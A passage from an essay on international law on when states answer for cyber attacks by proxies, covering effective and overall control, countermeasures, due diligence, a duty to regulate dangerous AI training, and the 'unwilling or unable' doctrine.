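In 1999 the appeals judges of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this approach as too strict. They were hearing the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of atrocities against non-Serb civilians. Some of the charges depended on whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb army. For an organised armed group, the judges required only *overall control*. A state had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as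 finance and equip it, but did not have to direct each operation. The judges kept a stricter test for individuals and for groups without much organisation. They found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army.

Eight years later, in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice considered the same army and the same foreign backer. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995, and Bosnia wanted the Court to hold Serbia responsible for genocide. Serbia had supplied the forces with money and weapons and had paid some of their officers' salaries. The Court found that the forces were neither organs of the Serbian state nor completely dependent on it, and that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia gave instructions for the massacre or had effective control of it. The Court therefore held that Serbia was not responsible for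 the genocide itself, but that it had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide.

The judges accepted that overall control might be a suitable test for whether a war is international, but refused to use it for state responsibility because it stretched the link between a state's conduct and its liability too far. The International Law Commission had drawn much the same distinction in 2001, noting that the Yugoslav tribunal judged individuals and had no mandate to rule on the responsibility of states. According to Chen and colleagues, most judges and scholars still favour effective control. The International Committee of the Red Cross is among the minority who want overall control for organised groups, and it repeated that view in 2025.

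### How much proof

The Court also said in *Bosnia v. Serbia* that evidence for charges of exceptional gravity must be "fully conclusive". Chen and colleagues list four standards that scholars find in international cases, and the Court's wording comes close to the highest:

- *beyond reasonable doubt*, which leaves no room for rational doubt
- *clear and convincing evidence*, which makes the claim highly probable
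- *preponderance of evidence*, which outweighs the evidence on the other side
- *prima facie evidence*, which is enough unless somebody rebuts it.

Effective control is especially hard to prove at the top of this range, because the proof must show control of the particular operation and the best evidence is usually in the accused government's files. Serbia gave the Court edited versions of its defence council's records, and the Court declined Bosnia's request to order full copies.

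The standard of proof for genocide would not necessarily apply to the case of the six hackers and the stopped cranes. Outside a courtroom, there is no fixed standard. Chen and colleagues say the prevailing opinion is that a victim needs more proof the more severe its intended response. The European members of the group think international law sets no standard for a state acting on its own, and that the state runs the risk of being wrong. Their Chinese colleagues want a minimum threshold, though they concede it may be hard to define.

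Some writers would make a state prove its innocence when an attack comes from its networks, since it has better access to the facts. Neither team thinks the law requires this. In the case of Besmark's port, shifting the burden of proof would be hard on Arland if its police really had nobody who could investigate, because Arland could neither solve the crime nor prove its innocence.

### Applying the tests to cyber operations

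The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is a restatement of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts. It is not binding and does not represent any government's views. It largely applies the Commission's rules to cyber operations. Rule 17 applies the tests of Articles 8 and 11 to private hackers, and the experts took effective control as the standard. They gave the example of a state that secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a widely used product, oversees the work and makes sure the product reaches the intended victims.

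*State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, recounts another of their examples. A state tells a hacker to plant malicious software in one government's networks, but the hacker uses the software against a third country instead. The state does not answer for that attack because it never told the hacker to carry it out.

The Council of Europe counts 35 states and two international organisations that have published views on how international law applies to cyber operations. Many of them repeat the wording of Article 8, as Canada, France and Japan do in the positions collected in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attribution*, without saying how much control they would require. Brazil and the Netherlands expressly require effective control, and the Dutch government adds that a financial contribution is not enough. Brazil also warns against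 lowering this standard because cyber attacks are hard to trace.

Germany's position is a little more flexible. It requires the state to control a specific operation or *set of operations*, but not to know or influence all the technical details. If a state's officer chose a gang's targets and could call off its attacks, the state would not avoid responsibility just because the officer did not know how the malware worked. Estonia requires reasonable proof rather than absolute certainty.

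### Where the ten rungs fall

Healey grades a government's involvement, whereas the law of attribution gives a yes or a no. The table applies the rules to his rungs.

| Rung | Is the attack the state's own act? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibited | No | None applies |
| 2. Prohibited but inadequate | No | None applies |
| 3. Ignored | No | None applies, since tolerating a group is not controlling it |
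| 4. Encouraged | No, unless the state later adopts the attack | Article 11 |
| 5. Shaped | No under effective control; occasionally under overall control | Article 8 |
| 6. Coordinated | Contested | Article 8 |
| 7. Ordered | Yes, for what the state ordered | Article 8 |
| 8. Rogue-conducted | Yes, if the unit acted in an official capacity | Articles 4 and 7 |
| 9. Executed | Yes | Article 4 |
| 10. Integrated | Yes | Article 4 for official forces, usually Article 8 for outsiders |

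On this view, a state is legally responsible from rung 7 upwards, with rung 6 in dispute. Chen and colleagues say that encouraging hackers, harbouring them, tolerating them or giving them money and tools is not enough under Article 8. Herpig counts an operation as state-backed from rung 4 upwards, so a government can back an attack in his sense without being legally responsible for it.

Rung 6 is difficult because Healey's description covers conduct on both sides of the legal line. Suppose an Arland officer mentions to the gang that several foreign ports have weak security, and the gang picks Besmark's. He has suggested a target, but he has not instructed the gang or gained any power over the attack. If he instead names the port and the hour and the gang does as he asks, a court could well treat his words as instructions, and the case would be close to rung 7. The overall control test would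 cover more of the cases between these two, if Arland also supported the gang and the gang was organised enough for the test to apply.

Overall control could also cover some attacks on rung 5. Healey grades one attack at a time, while the overall control test depends on the state's general relationship with the group. If Arland's intelligence service had helped to organise and plan the gang's work for years but had only handed over network plans for this attack, the attack would belong on rung 5 but might still be Arland's act under overall control.

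A government on rung 4 would become responsible for an attack if it adopted the attack as its own, as Iran did with the occupation of the US embassy in 1979. The Tallinn Manual suggests that a state may also adopt a private cyber attack by using its own capabilities to shield it from the victim's efforts to stop it. A minister's praise for the hackers on television does not amount to adoption.

Once an attack counts as the state's act, the state owes full reparation for it, whether the attack is on rung 7 or rung 10.

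### What the injured state may do

Besmark must show both that the attack is attributable to Arland and that it breaches one of Arland's obligations. It generally doesn't have to prove damage or an intent to harm, unless the particular obligation requires it. If Besmark can show attribution and breach, it can demand that Arland stop the attack and, where necessary, promise not to repeat it. Arland must also repair the damage by restoring what it can and paying for the rest.

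If Arland refuses, Besmark may suspend some of its own obligations towards Arland, which lawyers call taking *countermeasures*. Besmark might refuse landing rights that a treaty guarantees to Arland's airline. The Commission's articles and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024) set similar conditions:

- Arland must already have committed a wrongful act.
- Besmark must aim to make Arland comply, and may not simply punish it.
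- Besmark may suspend only obligations that it owes to Arland.
- It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.
- The measures must be in proportion to the injury, considering how grave the breach was and which rights were at stake.
- They must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

Besmark would normally also have to call on Arland to comply before acting. Governments disagree about how many of these conditions are binding. While the Commission was drafting its articles, the United States accepted necessity and proportionality but called the other conditions "far from clear", according to Chatham House (2024).

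If Besmark takes countermeasures and the hackers turn out to have had nothing to do with Arland's government, Besmark has itself broken the law, even if its judgement was reasonable at the time. A cautious victim therefore has reason to wait for better evidence. But if it waits until the attack is long over and the damage repaired, its countermeasures may look more like punishment than an attempt to make Arland comply.

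Besmark has milder options that do not depend on attribution. It can expel diplomats, end voluntary aid or restrict trade that no treaty protects. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts *retorsion*. In December 2016 the US government expelled 35 Russian intelligence officers and imposed sanctions over the theft and publication of emails from the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The Texas Law Review essay classifies these measures as retorsion.

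The law is less settled on what third states, those the attack did not injure, may do. In 2019 Estonia's president argued that they may join in countermeasures, and the French defence ministry took the opposite view a few months later. Chatham House takes the middle position that third states may help the injured state with its own countermeasures if their help is otherwise lawful. Where an obligation protects the common interest of a group of states, as a regional ban on nuclear weapons does, Article 48 lets any member of the group demand that a breach stop, even if the breach has not injured that member in particular.

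### Does the threshold reward deniable support?

The objection to effective control is that a government can plan around it by giving a gang money, tools and a safe place to work without ever directing a particular attack. Hakmeh and colleagues write that the high thresholds often let Russia evade responsibility for its cyber proxies. This arrangement weakens a government's control over its hackers, the problem that worried Herpig and Maurer. On this account, the law gives governments a reason not to control their proxies closely.

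The Texas Law Review essay argues more broadly that unrealistic demands for attribution, countermeasures poorly suited to cyber operations and weak retorsion together encourage intrusions. Its main example is the 2016 email theft. The FBI had warned the Democratic Party in September 2015 that hackers linked to the Russian government were in its systems, but the US government did not publicly blame Russia until October 2016. US agencies concluded that Russian military intelligence had carried out the operation, and a state's military is an organ under Article 4, so the delay does not show that effective control is the wrong test. A looser test for proxies would not have solved Washington's difficulties, which were evidence and politics.

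Defenders of the threshold can reply that, under the Nicaragua judgment, a state can answer for its deniable support even when the group's acts are not its own. Under the third view, it may also answer for failing to stop the group. Hakmeh and colleagues note that states can prosecute individual hackers and restrict their travel without attributing anything to Russia. The overall control test would not solve the problem either, because judges developed it for organised armed groups. Chen and colleagues doubt that it applies to loose collectives of hackers, which are held together more by shared opinions than by commanders and may lack the necessary structure.

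This reply is only partly convincing. If Arland answers for giving a gang tools but not for the attack, Besmark may find it much harder to recover its losses from the stopped port, and it still has to show that giving the tools broke a rule. The threshold therefore lowers the legal risk of working through proxies but doesn't remove it. How much it lowers the risk depends largely on what else the law requires of a government that knows about the gang.

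States that find the threshold too high can agree on a lower one, since Article 55 lets a special rule override the general ones. A treaty could make each member answer for certain acts of companies on its territory, whether or not it controlled the companies. Chen and colleagues think overall control might become a special rule for cyber operations if enough states adopt it in practice, but in 2025 they judged it too early to say that it had.

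## Third view: a state answers for what it fails to prevent

A government that knows about a gang and leaves it alone can break the law even if it doesn't control the gang. Under the duty of *due diligence*, a state must take reasonable steps to stop people from using its territory to harm other states. If it doesn't, it answers for its own inaction, not for the gang's attack. Besmark would have to prove that Arland's government knew about the hackers, or should have known, and could have done something, but not that anyone in the government instructed or controlled them.

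### Mines off the Albanian coast

The usual authority for the duty is *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice. In October 1946 four British warships were passing through the strait between Corfu and Albania, which the British navy had swept for mines and considered safe. One destroyer hit a mine in Albanian waters, and a second destroyer hit another mine while towing the damaged ship. The explosions killed 45 sailors.

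Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines itself, had conspired with Yugoslavia to have the Yugoslav navy lay them, or must at least have known about them. Laying the mines would put Albania on rung 9 of Healey's scale, while merely knowing about them would put it on rung 3. The judges gave no weight to the first claim, because Britain offered no evidence for it and Albania had only a few launches and motor boats. To prove the conspiracy, Britain produced a witness who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships, but the judges held that such a serious charge needed more certainty.

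The International Court of Justice never learned who laid the mines in the Corfu Channel, but it held Albania responsible because Albania knew about them and did not warn the ships. The court said a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

Albania denied knowing about the mines. The judges would not presume that it knew merely because the mines were in its waters, nor did they make it prove its ignorance. But they recognised that a victim often cannot get direct proof from inside another state's borders, so they let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt.

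Some of that evidence concerned what the coastguards could see. The minelayers had worked for at least two hours, at one point within about 500 metres of the shore. Naval experts sent a small, blacked-out motor ship past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and observers at the post clearly saw and heard it. The judges also considered Albania's behaviour. It guarded the strait so closely that it had fired towards British cruisers that May. After the British navy found the minefield, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not the mines, and it opened no inquiry.

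Hackers are harder to spot than ships, so Besmark could seldom show that somebody must have seen them. But it could point to Arland's behaviour, because a government that angrily rejects an accusation and never asks who was using its networks is acting much as Albania did.

### Influence abroad and companies at home

The Corfu judgment concerned a state's own waters, while in *Bosnia v. Serbia* the International Court of Justice considered a massacre in another country. The Genocide Convention required Serbia to use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide, though not to succeed. The judges found that Serbia's political, military and financial links gave it influence over the Bosnian Serb forces that no other party to the Convention had. Its leaders could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide once those forces had decided to occupy Srebrenica. They did nothing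 to prevent it and claimed that they had been powerless.

Serbia's support for the forces was not enough to make the genocide its own act, but it gave Serbia influence that it should have used to try to prevent the genocide. The Court declared that Serbia had breached this duty and treated the declaration as sufficient redress. It awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre. Besmark could face the same problem if it sought compensation for Arland's inaction, since it would have to show what difference reasonable steps would have made.

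The duty can also require a government to regulate companies. In July 2025, at the request of the UN General Assembly, the Court gave an advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, which carries weight but does not bind states. The Court says, in a passage quoted in a University of Auckland commentary, that a state may be responsible if it has not taken the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private emissions. The breach is the state's failure to regulate, regardless of who owns the source of the emissions. Due diligence here includes monitoring companies and enforcing the rules, so a government can't wait for a foreign complaint before it acts.

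### What a diligent government does

CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects many governments' positions on how the duty applies to cyber operations. Governments that accept the duty broadly agree on when a state breaches it. The operation must seriously harm another state's rights, and the state must have known or had reason to know about it, had some capacity to act, and failed to take reasonable steps.

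Knowledge is easiest to prove when the victim has warned the state. In Austria's example, a victim tells a state that a ransomware gang is working from its territory, and the state rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. That state has breached its duty, even if nobody can show that it was behind the attack. The call between presidents that Healey imagines could therefore have a legal effect as well as a political one.

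When a government has had no warning, the dispute is over *constructive knowledge*, meaning what it should have known. Norway thinks a government is more likely to be at fault for missing well-known malware than for missing a sophisticated new program. New Zealand would count only actual knowledge, if the duty applied at all. Several governments that accept constructive knowledge, including Austria, Ireland and Norway, say this standard does not oblige them to monitor everything on their networks.

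A government's capacity affects what it should notice and what it should do. Canada would probably not expect a state with limited technical means to respond to an attack it had failed to detect, but would expect a response once the state knew of it. Estonia lists possible steps, such as sharing data, investigating, prosecuting the attackers and accepting help from the victim. Austria says a government must at least tell the injured state what is happening.

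States have not agreed on a threshold for serious harm. Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption, while the Czech Republic includes non-physical harm, such as interference with a hospital's systems. Besmark would have a much better case if its port had lost a week's trade than if the cranes had stopped for ten minutes.

The duty can also fall on a country whose only connection with the attack is a computer on its territory. The Dutch government says it may ask another state to shut down servers that attackers are using, wherever the attackers are and whether or not a state is behind them. In Lin's story, Greece could breach its duty if it ignored a well-supported request to stop George, but it would have done nothing wrong just because he was there.

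### Where the low rungs divide

The law on control treats the bottom three rungs alike, because the attack is not the state's own act on any of them, but the duty of due diligence distinguishes between them. The table assumes that this duty applies to cyber operations and that the harm to Besmark is serious.

| What Arland's government does | Rung | Has it breached its duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Its police are hunting the hackers | 1 | No |
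| Its police take reasonable steps and fail | 2 | No |
| It cannot afford investigators | 2 | Probably not, if it passes on what it knows and takes the steps it can |
| It deliberately keeps its police too weak to investigate | 2 | Probably |
| It could close the gang's office but fears its voters | 2 or 3 | Usually |
| It knows about the gang and tells the police to leave it alone | 3 | Yes |
| It does not know about the gang and had no reason to | None | No |

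This division avoids the overlap between Healey's rungs 2 and 3, because a minister who holds back the police to keep his seat has the capacity to act. The law could excuse him only if fear of voters counted as incapacity. Estonia says the duty must take account of a state's "technical, political and legal capacities", which leaves some room for that argument.

A government that keeps itself weak is harder to judge. Austria would require every state to maintain a minimum of official technical infrastructure and capacity, which would prevent a government from escaping the duty by never hiring investigators. But somebody would still have to decide whether Arland lacked the money to investigate or had chosen not to spend it. A country that spends heavily on its own military hackers and nothing on investigating private ones would have trouble claiming poverty.

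The duty also applies above rung 3. Japan gives the example of a state that funds a group and receives a credible warning that the group may be about to attack another country's critical infrastructure. Japan presumes that the state must use its influence to prevent the attack, much as the Court expected of Serbia. This partly closes the loophole left by the effective control test, because a government that supports a gang has less excuse for doing nothing.

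### Whether the duty binds in cyberspace

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" by digital means. The experts wrote "should" rather than "must" and placed the sentence among voluntary norms. The Tallinn Manual instead treats due diligence as binding law. Its Rule 6 requires a state not to let anyone use its territory for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations.

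According to CCDCOE, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are among the states that accept a binding duty. The African Union accepts it too, as long as the duty takes account of each state's means. Britain, Israel, New Zealand and the United States are not convinced. Britain argues that states would not have called the UN norm voluntary if they already considered themselves bound. Canada is still studying the question. China departs from the usual formula by forbidding a state to allow activities that undermine another's "national security or interests", which could cover a newspaper website that has violated nobody's rights.

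The US government says it has not found the state practice needed to establish this duty as a general legal obligation, but also that a state "must take reasonable steps" once someone has notified it of harmful activity from its territory. If Besmark clearly warned Arland, the US and German governments would therefore probably expect much the same response.

They could still disagree about what Besmark may do if Arland refuses. If the duty is binding, Arland has committed a wrongful act and Besmark may take countermeasures. *Domestic and international approaches to combating ransomware* (van Benthem and Radu, 2026) says this could apply to states that harbour ransomware gangs. If the norm is only voluntary, Besmark would need to find another breach or limit itself to unfriendly but lawful steps. It might find one, since states have several related duties to protect people and other states.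 *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* (Coco and de Souza Dias) describes these duties as a patchwork. Human rights treaties, for instance, require states to protect people within their jurisdiction from foreseeable threats, including those from private groups.

A breach by Arland would not entitle Besmark to do the police work itself. Three weeks after the Corfu explosions, the British navy swept the strait for mines against Albania's wishes, partly to secure them as evidence. The International Court of Justice (1949) accepted that Albania had completely failed in its duties, but held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty. France says a failure of due diligence in cyberspace can justify countermeasures but not force.

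### When failure to act becomes the attack itself

Some scholars would attach heavier consequences to inaction. CCDCOE cites the legal scholar Luke Chircop's proposal to treat due diligence as a standard of attribution. Under his proposal, if Arland failed to take reasonable steps, the attack itself would count as Arland's act. Besmark could then claim for the whole loss at the port without separating the part that Arland's inaction caused.

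*A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examines a milder approach, in which the victim acts against a careless state because it cannot identify or reach the attacker. For example, one state might use computers in a second to stir up violence in a third, which can trace the operation only to the second. If the second state knows about the operation and does nothing, the victim may take countermeasures against it for its own breach of due diligence. The essay presents this approach as attractive but warns that it could multiply countermeasures and make relations between states less stable. The victim and the second state might punish each other while the state that planned the operation stays out of the dispute.

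The usual objections to a strong duty apply with more force to Chircop's version. A government that had to answer for every attack it should have noticed would have a reason to watch everyone's traffic. Austria says that states may not use due diligence as an excuse to infringe human rights. Cost is another objection. Van Benthem and Radu observe that many measures against ransomware require resources that developing states may not have. A poor country whose badly protected computers attracted foreign criminals could be legally responsible for their attacks.

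The narrower duty largely avoids both problems if it depends on the state's capacity and does not require constant monitoring. It also leaves a government that tolerates attacks some reason not to start ordering them. But such a government may owe little or nothing for an attack it could have stopped.

### A duty to regulate dangerous AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI development because it might cause human extinction. They start from the *precautionary principle*, which holds that states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a threat of serious or irreversible harm. They regard this as a general principle of international law that applies beyond environmental protection. They combine it with the right to life, which requires governments to refrain from killing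 people and to protect them from threats.

The argument depends on whether extinction by AI is a foreseeable threat or only a conceivable one. *Responding to Ransomware Within the Boundaries of International Law* (van Benthem and Radu, 2025) gives the UN Human Rights Committee's formula as a duty to take reasonable measures against "reasonably foreseeable threats to life" from private parties. Druzin and colleagues concede that scientists disagree on the probability of extinction and that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, but they argue that the harm would be so great that uncertainty cannot excuse inaction. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

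The survey is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not show which training runs create it. Even if the legal argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate, not a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments could try to meet that duty with safety tests, licences or a ban.

A more modest proposal is to regulate the companies that rent out computing power. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI-enabled influence, surveillance and cyber operations, suggests that governments could meet their due diligence obligations this way, where those obligations apply. The companies might have to identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activities and sometimes cut off access. Such rules would also affect what a government should know about AI training. With good records, a government could hardly overlook ten thousand chips working on one job, but it might miss sixteen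 chips in an office even if it made every reasonable inspection.

One of Israel's reasons for doubting that the duty applies in cyberspace is weaker for large AI data centres. Israel points out that much of the recent practice on due diligence comes from environmental law, where a state can usually oversee the source of the harm, such as a power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. A large AI data centre is also private, but it is a fixed building that a government can license and inspect. In that respect it is more like a power plant than a network of hijacked home computers.

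### A training run that has harmed nobody

Suppose a company in Arland trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and leaves it unused on its own machines. No treaty limits training runs of this size. Besmark believes the model is dangerous and complains that Arland should have stopped the company.

The Corfu rule does little to help Besmark. The company has done nothing contrary to Besmark's rights, and its conduct has not had the serious consequences that the Tallinn Manual requires. Ireland thinks governments should act earlier, when they know of an identifiable risk that people in their jurisdiction *intend* to carry out potentially harmful cyber activities, but the company does not intend to attack anyone.

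Besmark might reply that Albania had to warn ships about the mines before any ship struck one. If the British squadron had passed safely by luck, Albania would still have kept silent about a deadly danger. That is a fair reply, but the judges did not have to decide whether silence would have been a breach without an explosion. No one doubted, either, that mines in a shipping lane were dangerous, whereas Arland could argue that the model was harmless or useful.

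In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court expected Serbia to act on a serious risk, but held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. By the same reasoning, Arland might have a duty to intervene in a dangerous training run but bear no responsibility for failing to do so unless the feared harm occurred, and if that harm were human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim.

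The climate opinion offers better support for an earlier breach. According to the Court, the duty to prevent harm to the environment arises when there is a *risk* of significant harm, and it applies to climate change even though the problem is global and has many contributors. Costa Rica takes a similar approach beyond environmental law, saying that states must take appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least reduce the risk, even if the activity is lawful. On this view, Arland might be in breach because it had no rules for dangerous training. But scientists can measure global warming and trace it to emissions, while Besmark would first have to establish that this kind of training creates a serious risk, which is the point in dispute.

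Besmark therefore has a reasonable argument that Arland should regulate AI, but a weak argument that existing law required Arland to stop this particular run. A treaty with a fixed ceiling would spare Besmark from proving the danger, but its drafters would still have to decide how much to demand of each government. If they required only reasonable efforts, a government that inspected its data centres carefully but missed a hidden one would not be in breach, even while the forbidden run continued. That government would be in breach, however hard it had tried, if the treaty required it to ensure that no such run took place.

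## Fourth view: act against the danger whatever the government's part

A forbidden training run in Arland is equally dangerous to Besmark whether Arland's government missed it, tolerated it or ordered it. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that Besmark should stop the run first and decide who is to blame afterwards. International law has a similar but disputed rule for armed groups, the *unwilling or unable* doctrine. It allows a state that has been attacked to use force against the attackers inside another country if the government there will not or cannot stop them.

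The main argument for acting first is that establishing the government's part can take too long. The US government took more than a year after the FBI's first warning to publicly blame Russia for the theft of the Democratic Party's emails, and a training run may last only weeks. The government's part also makes little difference to what has to be stopped. If Besmark knows which servers are attacking its port, it can disable the right ones even if it is wrong about what Arland's ministers knew. If it takes countermeasures against Arland because of the same mistake, it may injure a state that did nothing wrong. A government also gains less by keeping its distance from a gang if the response does not depend on how close their ties are.

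This reasoning disposes of only one question about blame. Besmark still has to know which machines are doing the harm and where they are.

### When the host will not or cannot act

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it, the host country consents or, under Article 51, the state is defending itself against an armed attack. Self-defence must also be prompt, necessary and in proportion to the threat. In *Unwilling or Unable* (2012), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks bases the doctrine on the requirement of necessity. When one state attacks another, the victim must ask whether anything short of force would end the danger. When a group attacks from a country that is not in conflict with the victim, the victim must also ask whether the government there is willing and able to end it. If it is, force is unnecessary and therefore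 unlawful. If not, the victim may use as much force as it needs to remove the threat from the group.

Deeks traces the rule to the law of neutrality, which requires a neutral country to keep warring states from using its territory. She lists 39 cases over nearly two centuries in which a state used force in another country, without that country's consent, against attacks that came wholly or mainly from an armed group or a third state.

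Governments relied on the doctrine more often after September 2001. The day after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in a resolution about them, although the attackers were not a state. In 2002 Russia bombed Chechen rebels in Georgia on the ground that Georgia would not or could not suppress them. The United States criticised the bombing, although it used the same test itself. In 2008 Colombia bombed a rebel camp just inside Ecuador and killed the rebels' second-in-command. The Organization of American States condemned the bombing. In May 2011 US forces entered Pakistan to capture or kill Osama bin Laden. US officials did not tell the Pakistani government beforehand because they feared a warning might compromise the raid. Pakistan protested at the "unauthorized unilateral action".

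On this view, a state may act against a group abroad even if the host government has not helped the group. When US aircraft struck Iraqi militias in Syria in February 2021, nobody alleged that Syria had directed, controlled or even supported them, according to Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors*.

Deeks objects that governments invoke the test without explaining what it requires, so it hardly restrains them. From past practice she derives five requirements. The victim should:

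- seek the host's consent or cooperation before acting alone
- ask the host to deal with the threat, and give it enough time
- make a reasonable assessment of the host's control and capacity in the area
- make a reasonable assessment of the means the host proposes to use
- consider its past dealings with the host.

Suppose the Arland gang's next attack drops a container onto a crowded quay in Besmark and kills dozens, and the gang threatens another. Even if the deaths make this an armed attack, Besmark must still call Arland before it does anything else. If Arland promises a police raid within two days, Besmark has to decide whether that is soon enough. If Arland's police leaked Besmark's last request to the gang, Besmark has reason to doubt the promise.

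Deeks considers rules that would give the host's conduct more weight. One would allow force only if the host had helped the group, which resembles the second view. She thinks states would ignore it because they will not accept repeated attacks without responding. Another would allow force only if the host had failed to show due diligence, perhaps with a right to damages. She finds this more reasonable, but it would leave the victim defenceless against attacks from a country whose government was doing its best and failing to stop them. Damages would come too late for the people killed, and a poor host might be unable to pay them.

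### The weak host and the tolerant host

The doctrine treats governments on rungs 2 and 3 of Healey's scale alike. Arland is unable to stop the gang if it has no investigators, and unwilling if the minister is protecting the gang. Besmark may use force in either case, provided the other conditions hold. Besmark does not need to know whether the police are weak because the country is poor or because the government wanted them weak, a distinction that Byman and the due diligence lawyers had so much trouble with.

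The doctrine's main practical advantage is that a victim does not have to prove the host's motives if it can show that the host lacks the means to act. Deeks notes that outsiders can generally assess a state's capabilities more easily than its intentions. She tentatively suggests clear and convincing evidence as the standard of proof, though the standard might vary with the size of the threat.

Deeks also expects a clear test to give governments a reason to become stronger. A host that wants to keep foreign troops out has to be able to deal with dangerous groups itself and cannot use weakness as an excuse. She concedes that this incentive may not sway a dictator who keeps his army weak for fear of a coup.

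But the doctrine allows a foreign attack on a state whose government has done nothing wrong. Ruys (2019), in *Unable or Unwilling*, sees no basic conflict between this result and the law of state responsibility, which already excuses some acts done out of necessity or distress. Necessity, unlike countermeasures, does not require an earlier wrong by the state that is harmed.

Some lawyers accept that the victim may act in both cases but do not think the two hosts should be treated alike afterwards. Ohlin (2022), in *Disentangling the Unwilling or Unable Standard for Foreign Intervention*, argues that the same theory does not justify both halves of the doctrine. Blum and Goldberg (2022), in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, compare the victim with someone who damages a neighbour's property to escape an emergency. English and American private law allows a sailor in a storm to tie up at a stranger's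 dock, but he must pay if his boat damages it. They argue that a state that enters the territory of an *unable* host should likewise pay for the damage it causes there, apart from harm to the attackers and other legitimate targets. Fairness might also require it to pay for violating the host's sovereignty.

Blum and Goldberg's proposal strengthens the case for acting first, because the host's part in the attack would still determine who pays. Besmark could stop the gang in time and argue later about whether Arland was helpless or complicit. But money would not make up for every mistake, such as a missile strike on the wrong building that killed the people inside.

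### Who accepts the doctrine

According to Blum and Goldberg, at least ten countries openly endorse the doctrine, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United States. Britain has alluded to it in justifying air strikes on the Islamic State group in Syria. Russia, however, backed away from the doctrine when other countries used it in Syria, and France seemed to accept its use against Islamic State but then took a narrower position in a 2019 paper on cyberspace.

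Several other countries have serious misgivings about this view. Opponents argue that peace depends on reading the ban on force broadly and the exception for self-defence narrowly. In their view, a state may use force only against another state's attack, including one carried out by irregular fighters whom that state has sent. They say a state attacked by an independent group should rely on diplomacy, extradition, police or military cooperation, or the Security Council. Critics add that a few powerful countries invented the doctrine for their own convenience, and that the countries where they use it can rarely use it against them.

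The doctrine's legal status depends on whether it has become *customary law*, which forms only when states follow a practice because they believe the law obliges them to. Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (2015) points out that Deeks herself found no case in which a state clearly said it applied the test because the law obliged it to. Later endorsements have strengthened the doctrine's position, but Opinio Juris' *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike* (2026) describes the dispute as still open.

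The International Court of Justice has been more cautious than the doctrine's supporters. In a 2004 advisory opinion, it declined to treat the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank as self-defence, partly because Israel had not claimed that a foreign state was responsible for the attacks it wanted to prevent. That reasoning would exclude most uses of the doctrine. A year later, in a case between Congo and Uganda, the Court left open whether states have a right of self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces, saying it did not need to decide.

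### The strike on Doha

On 9 September 2025, Israeli aircraft struck a compound used by senior Hamas leaders in Doha, the capital of Qatar. According to Just Security's *Striking Hamas in Qatar*, the leaders were taking part in ceasefire talks with Israel that Qatar, Egypt and the United States were brokering. The five targets included Khalil al-Hayya, Hamas's chief negotiator. Gannon writes in *Unwilling, Unable, and Unavoidable* that Israel concluded within days that the strike had not achieved its aim.

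Gannon notes that Qatar had neither attacked Israel nor planned to. Israel complained that Qatar sheltered people who had. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the next day that Qatar and other states that harboured terrorists must expel them or bring them to justice, and that Israel would act if they did not. He was in effect accusing Qatar of being unwilling to act, since nobody seriously doubted that its police could find the compound.

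An essay in Lawfare argues that Israel did not show that Qatar was unwilling or unable to prevent Hamas's armed operations. Israel had time to ask for Qatari cooperation, coordinate with Washington or go to the Security Council, so force was not necessary. Under Deeks's requirements, not asking is a serious failing, because a victim state that never asks the host to act learns little about whether it would. Israel could reply that word of a request might have reached the targets, as the United States feared in Pakistan. But the same objection would apply to any government that talks to an armed group, which a mediator can hardly avoid doing.

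The Doha strike shows how much the doctrine leaves to the judgement of the state that wants to use force. Israel had been attacked earlier, judged Qatar's intentions itself and carried out the strike. Deeks accepts that the victim must make the first decision when it has no time to wait for the Security Council. Her requirements are meant to give other states something definite to check afterwards.

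### Adding up small attacks

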